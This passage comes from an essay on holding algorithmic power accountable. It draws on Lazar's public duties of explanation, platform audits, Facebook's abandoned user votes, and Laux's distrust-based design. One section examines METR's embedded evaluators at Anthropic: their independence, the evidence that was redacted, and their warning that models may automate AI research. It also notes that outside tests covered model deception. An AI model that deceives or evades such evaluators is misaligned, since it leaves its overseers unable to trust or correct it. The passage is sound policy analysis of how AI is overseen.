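Learning how the ranking works would help a user plan, but the platform could still change it. X, for instance, decided on its own to disclose some ranking weights in 2023 and to withhold the real ones in 2025. Republican political theorists would say that domination ends only when the people subject to a power can force it to keep to terms they helped to set, for instance through legislation and courts. Understanding matters because people need to know when someone has broken those terms. Being able to leave also helps, and middleware is attractive partly because it makes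 leaving easier.

### What the powerful owe the whole community

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, shares the republicans' suspicion of power but not their ideal. He thinks removing every possibility of interference is impossible, and trying to would be undesirable. A regulator strong enough to restrain every platform could also interfere with people. Republicans can reasonably reply that a regulator under effective checks does not act at will. But checks vary in effectiveness, so freedom from domination becomes a matter of degree, much like the reduced risk of wrongful interference that Lazar prefers to discuss.

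He also thinks "domination" combines concerns that are better kept separate. One is the risk of interference. Another is equality, which suffers when some people have power over others. A third is collective self-determination, meaning that people jointly shape the terms on which they live.

Lazar says that people govern when they settle, implement and enforce the norms of an institution. Both states and companies can do this. The chief executive of the firm behind COMPAS, the risk score used in American courts, could affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness. Previously, no individual could do that without going through legislatures or courts. Even wise and kind rulers must follow proper procedures and have the right to govern, which Lazar thinks comes from democratic authorisation.

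People can authorise something only if they can see it. Lazar imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables by a secret random draw and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up rubbish you didn't drop. He may really have been appointed, but you can't check, so his order gives you no reason to obey. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give its constables authority.

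Having authority isn't enough if the constable can't prove it. Officials might count votes honestly behind locked doors and announce the right winner, but the losing side would have no reason to accept the result, and getting people to accept a result they dislike is much of the point of an election. Lazar therefore requires publicity, which means that any reasonably competent member of the community can find out whether those in power are governing properly.

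The powerful therefore owe explanations mainly to the community, not only to the person a decision affects. Suppose a benefits agency rejects a fraudulent claim by using a rule that no legislature approved. The fraudster may have no grounds for complaint, but everyone else does, because the agency has governed them without permission. Vredenburgh argues for a right to explanation that protects individuals, and Lazar regards that argument as complementary to this one.

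An institution that owes explanations to everyone must be able to explain its system when the community asks, but it doesn't have to explain every decision. Lazar thinks it can do this without giving a technical account of a complex model. It has to show which rules it applied, what data it used, whether it treated similar people alike, whether a trivial change in the data would have reversed the result, and who made the important choices and on whose authority. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) similarly holds that people's understanding of a system's structure, limits and accountability can make an institution legitimate.

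Online copyright shows why the record of authority matters. Governments generally don't hold platforms liable for pirated material that the platforms promptly block. Platforms built software to find this material, and it removes too much because they want to avoid costs and lawsuits. Lazar says the platforms are in effect rewriting copyright law, which nobody authorised them to do.

Some people would rather have an accurate system than one that can be explained, as a patient might prefer an effective drug to one whose workings doctors understand. Lazar replies that doctors can test a drug in trials and usually want what their patients want. Many automated decisions cannot be tested this way, and the people making them do not usually share the aims of the people affected. If a court jails a defendant because software predicts another crime, nobody can find out whether the defendant would have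 committed it.

Another objection is that people would cheat a system they understood. Lazar proposes explaining the system privately to their representatives, as an army explains its operations to elected politicians but not to the enemy. This solves the cheating problem, but citizens then have to trust their representatives and can't check what the briefing left out.

### Audits and access to data

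*Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (Bodo, Helberger and colleagues, 2017) describes how even the public's representatives had little information about personalised media. Anyone could once see the same front page as their neighbours, and firms such as Nielsen measured what whole countries watched. A personalised feed is private, so nobody could tell what millions of people were being shown overall. Banks are secretive too, but they face stress tests, independent audits and legal duties to disclose. Bodo and colleagues expected platforms to go without such oversight for the foreseeable future.

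The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks they pose to society, undergo an independent audit every year, and give approved researchers access to internal data to study those risks. The audits are the weak point, because platforms choose and pay their own auditors. The procedure for requesting internal data began only in October 2025. That December the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to data that was already public.

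Auditors can change a company's behaviour without any legal power if they publish specific results. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that classified faces as male or female. It misclassified darker-skinned women far more often than lighter-skinned men. A follow-up by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that all three companies named in the audit had improved. IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from about 35 to 17 per cent, and Microsoft's from about 21 to 2 per cent. Amazon, which the first audit had not covered, had an error rate of about 31 per cent for the same group. The comparison suggests that publicity caused much of the improvement, though three companies are a small sample. More accurate software can be more useful for surveillance that the public might prefer to forbid.

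Laws that require audits can leave the public unable to tell who is complying. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to publish bias audits of certain automated hiring tools. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits. They couldn't tell how many of the others had broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their software, and the city gave no one a reliable way to find out which employers had to publish audits.

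### Governing a feed together

From 2009, Facebook promised to be bound by its users' votes on changes to its policies if 30 per cent of them took part. In December 2012, about 670,000 people voted on changes that included abolishing the votes, and 88 per cent were against. Facebook had a billion users, so the result would have been binding only if some 300 million had voted, and the company abolished the system. Users had a say only for as long as the company wanted them to, which is what republican political theorists mean by being subject to someone's will.

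Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving social media for democratic discourse*, propose ways to share control more continuously. Communities could design and publish feeds based on their own values. Users could vote each day on a temporary priority, such as more local news. They could also choose between audited ranking programs, modify them and compare the results side by side. Platforms could also show opinions in proportion to how many users hold them, so that a loud minority does not look like a majority.

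Cheng and colleagues say that nobody has seriously attempted to design social media for democratic discourse beyond small experiments, so it is not known how well these mechanisms would work. If few people voted in a daily ballot, it could fail as Facebook's votes did, or an organised group could decide the result. Majorities can also be unfair to minorities, and a feed that showed opinions in proportion to their support would rarely show an unpopular one that was right. Setting a few general rules by vote and leaving the rest to individuals might work better. Cheng and colleagues also note that companies drop changes that reduce their advertising revenue too much, so a community might need to own the platform, or pay for it, before its votes had much effect.

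### Evaluators inside AI companies

Outsiders can test a feed by opening accounts, but not an AI model that its developer uses only internally. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The company says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. It therefore lets evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. This is close to Lazar's private briefing, except that the evaluators are unelected and don't represent the public.

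Anthropic gave six METR staff equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require them to remove certain sensitive information. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

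The first results came in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR publicly disagreed with its host on a question that no outsider could have investigated. It thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

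Readers could not check much of the reasoning, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR had the right to disclose the removal and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Earlier in the year, it had run a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report notes. How much the public can see evidently varies with the subject.

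Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models before release. For GPT-5, the areas tested included deception, offensive hacking and how well the model could work by itself over long periods. These tests can't show how much a model is speeding up its developer's own research. METR could study this at Anthropic because it had access to internal data.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, too many ties to the company, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors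 whom regulators place inside banks. But a bank can't remove its supervisors, and their regulator can give the bank orders.

SE Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its disagreement. That disagreement is some evidence of METR's independence. It doesn't answer the point about authority, because METR can tell the public that a threshold may have been crossed, but someone else has to make the company act.

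### Designing institutions on the assumption that they will fail

The main objection to collective control is that institutions may serve those they are supposed to watch, and the evaluators' ties to the companies are an example. Institutions may also understand no more than citizens do, which is a risk if a city council has to approve a police algorithm, as Green proposes.

Johann Laux accepts both dangers in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that the people who oversee AI may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and that the rules should anticipate this. Democracies already do so for politicians. Nobody has to think a particular president is corrupt to support elections every few years and courts that can overrule the government. Laux takes six principles from democratic theory and applies them to AI oversight. At Marta's lender, they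 might work like this:

| Principle | What it could mean for the lender |
|---|---|
| Justification | It must give evidence that its reviewers reduce errors |
| Periodical mandates | Reviewers serve for a limited time, then need reappointment |
| Collective decisions | Several people decide on changes to the formula |
| Limited competence | The team that checks the formula can't also set sales targets |
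| Justiciability and accountability | Applicants can take a review to court, and reviewers answer for it |
| Transparency | Outsiders can see how the reviews work and what they find |

These rules make capture harder because a company would have to win over several bodies with different interests, and keep winning them over as their members changed. They also partly solve the problem of who oversees the overseers, because courts, auditors, journalists and regulators can watch each other, so no final overseer has to be beyond suspicion. By this standard, the evaluators at Anthropic provide some justification and transparency, but the public cannot challenge a redaction in court.

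Adding checks out of distrust slows good decisions as well as bad ones. A reviewer who must defend every decision may also stop taking risks, as Sterz and colleagues warned about overseers who have to report every override. And a large company can afford to comply with rules that would ruin a small competitor.

The principles help less with ignorance. Several people who decide together may catch one member's mistake, but institutions that all rely on a company's account of its model will share any errors in that account. They need independent evidence, which is a reason to give researchers data and let auditors run their own tests. If not even the developer can explain how a system will behave, an institution can still put the burden of proof on whoever wants to use it. For example, a council that doesn't understand a police department's algorithm can refuse to approve it until someone explains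 it.
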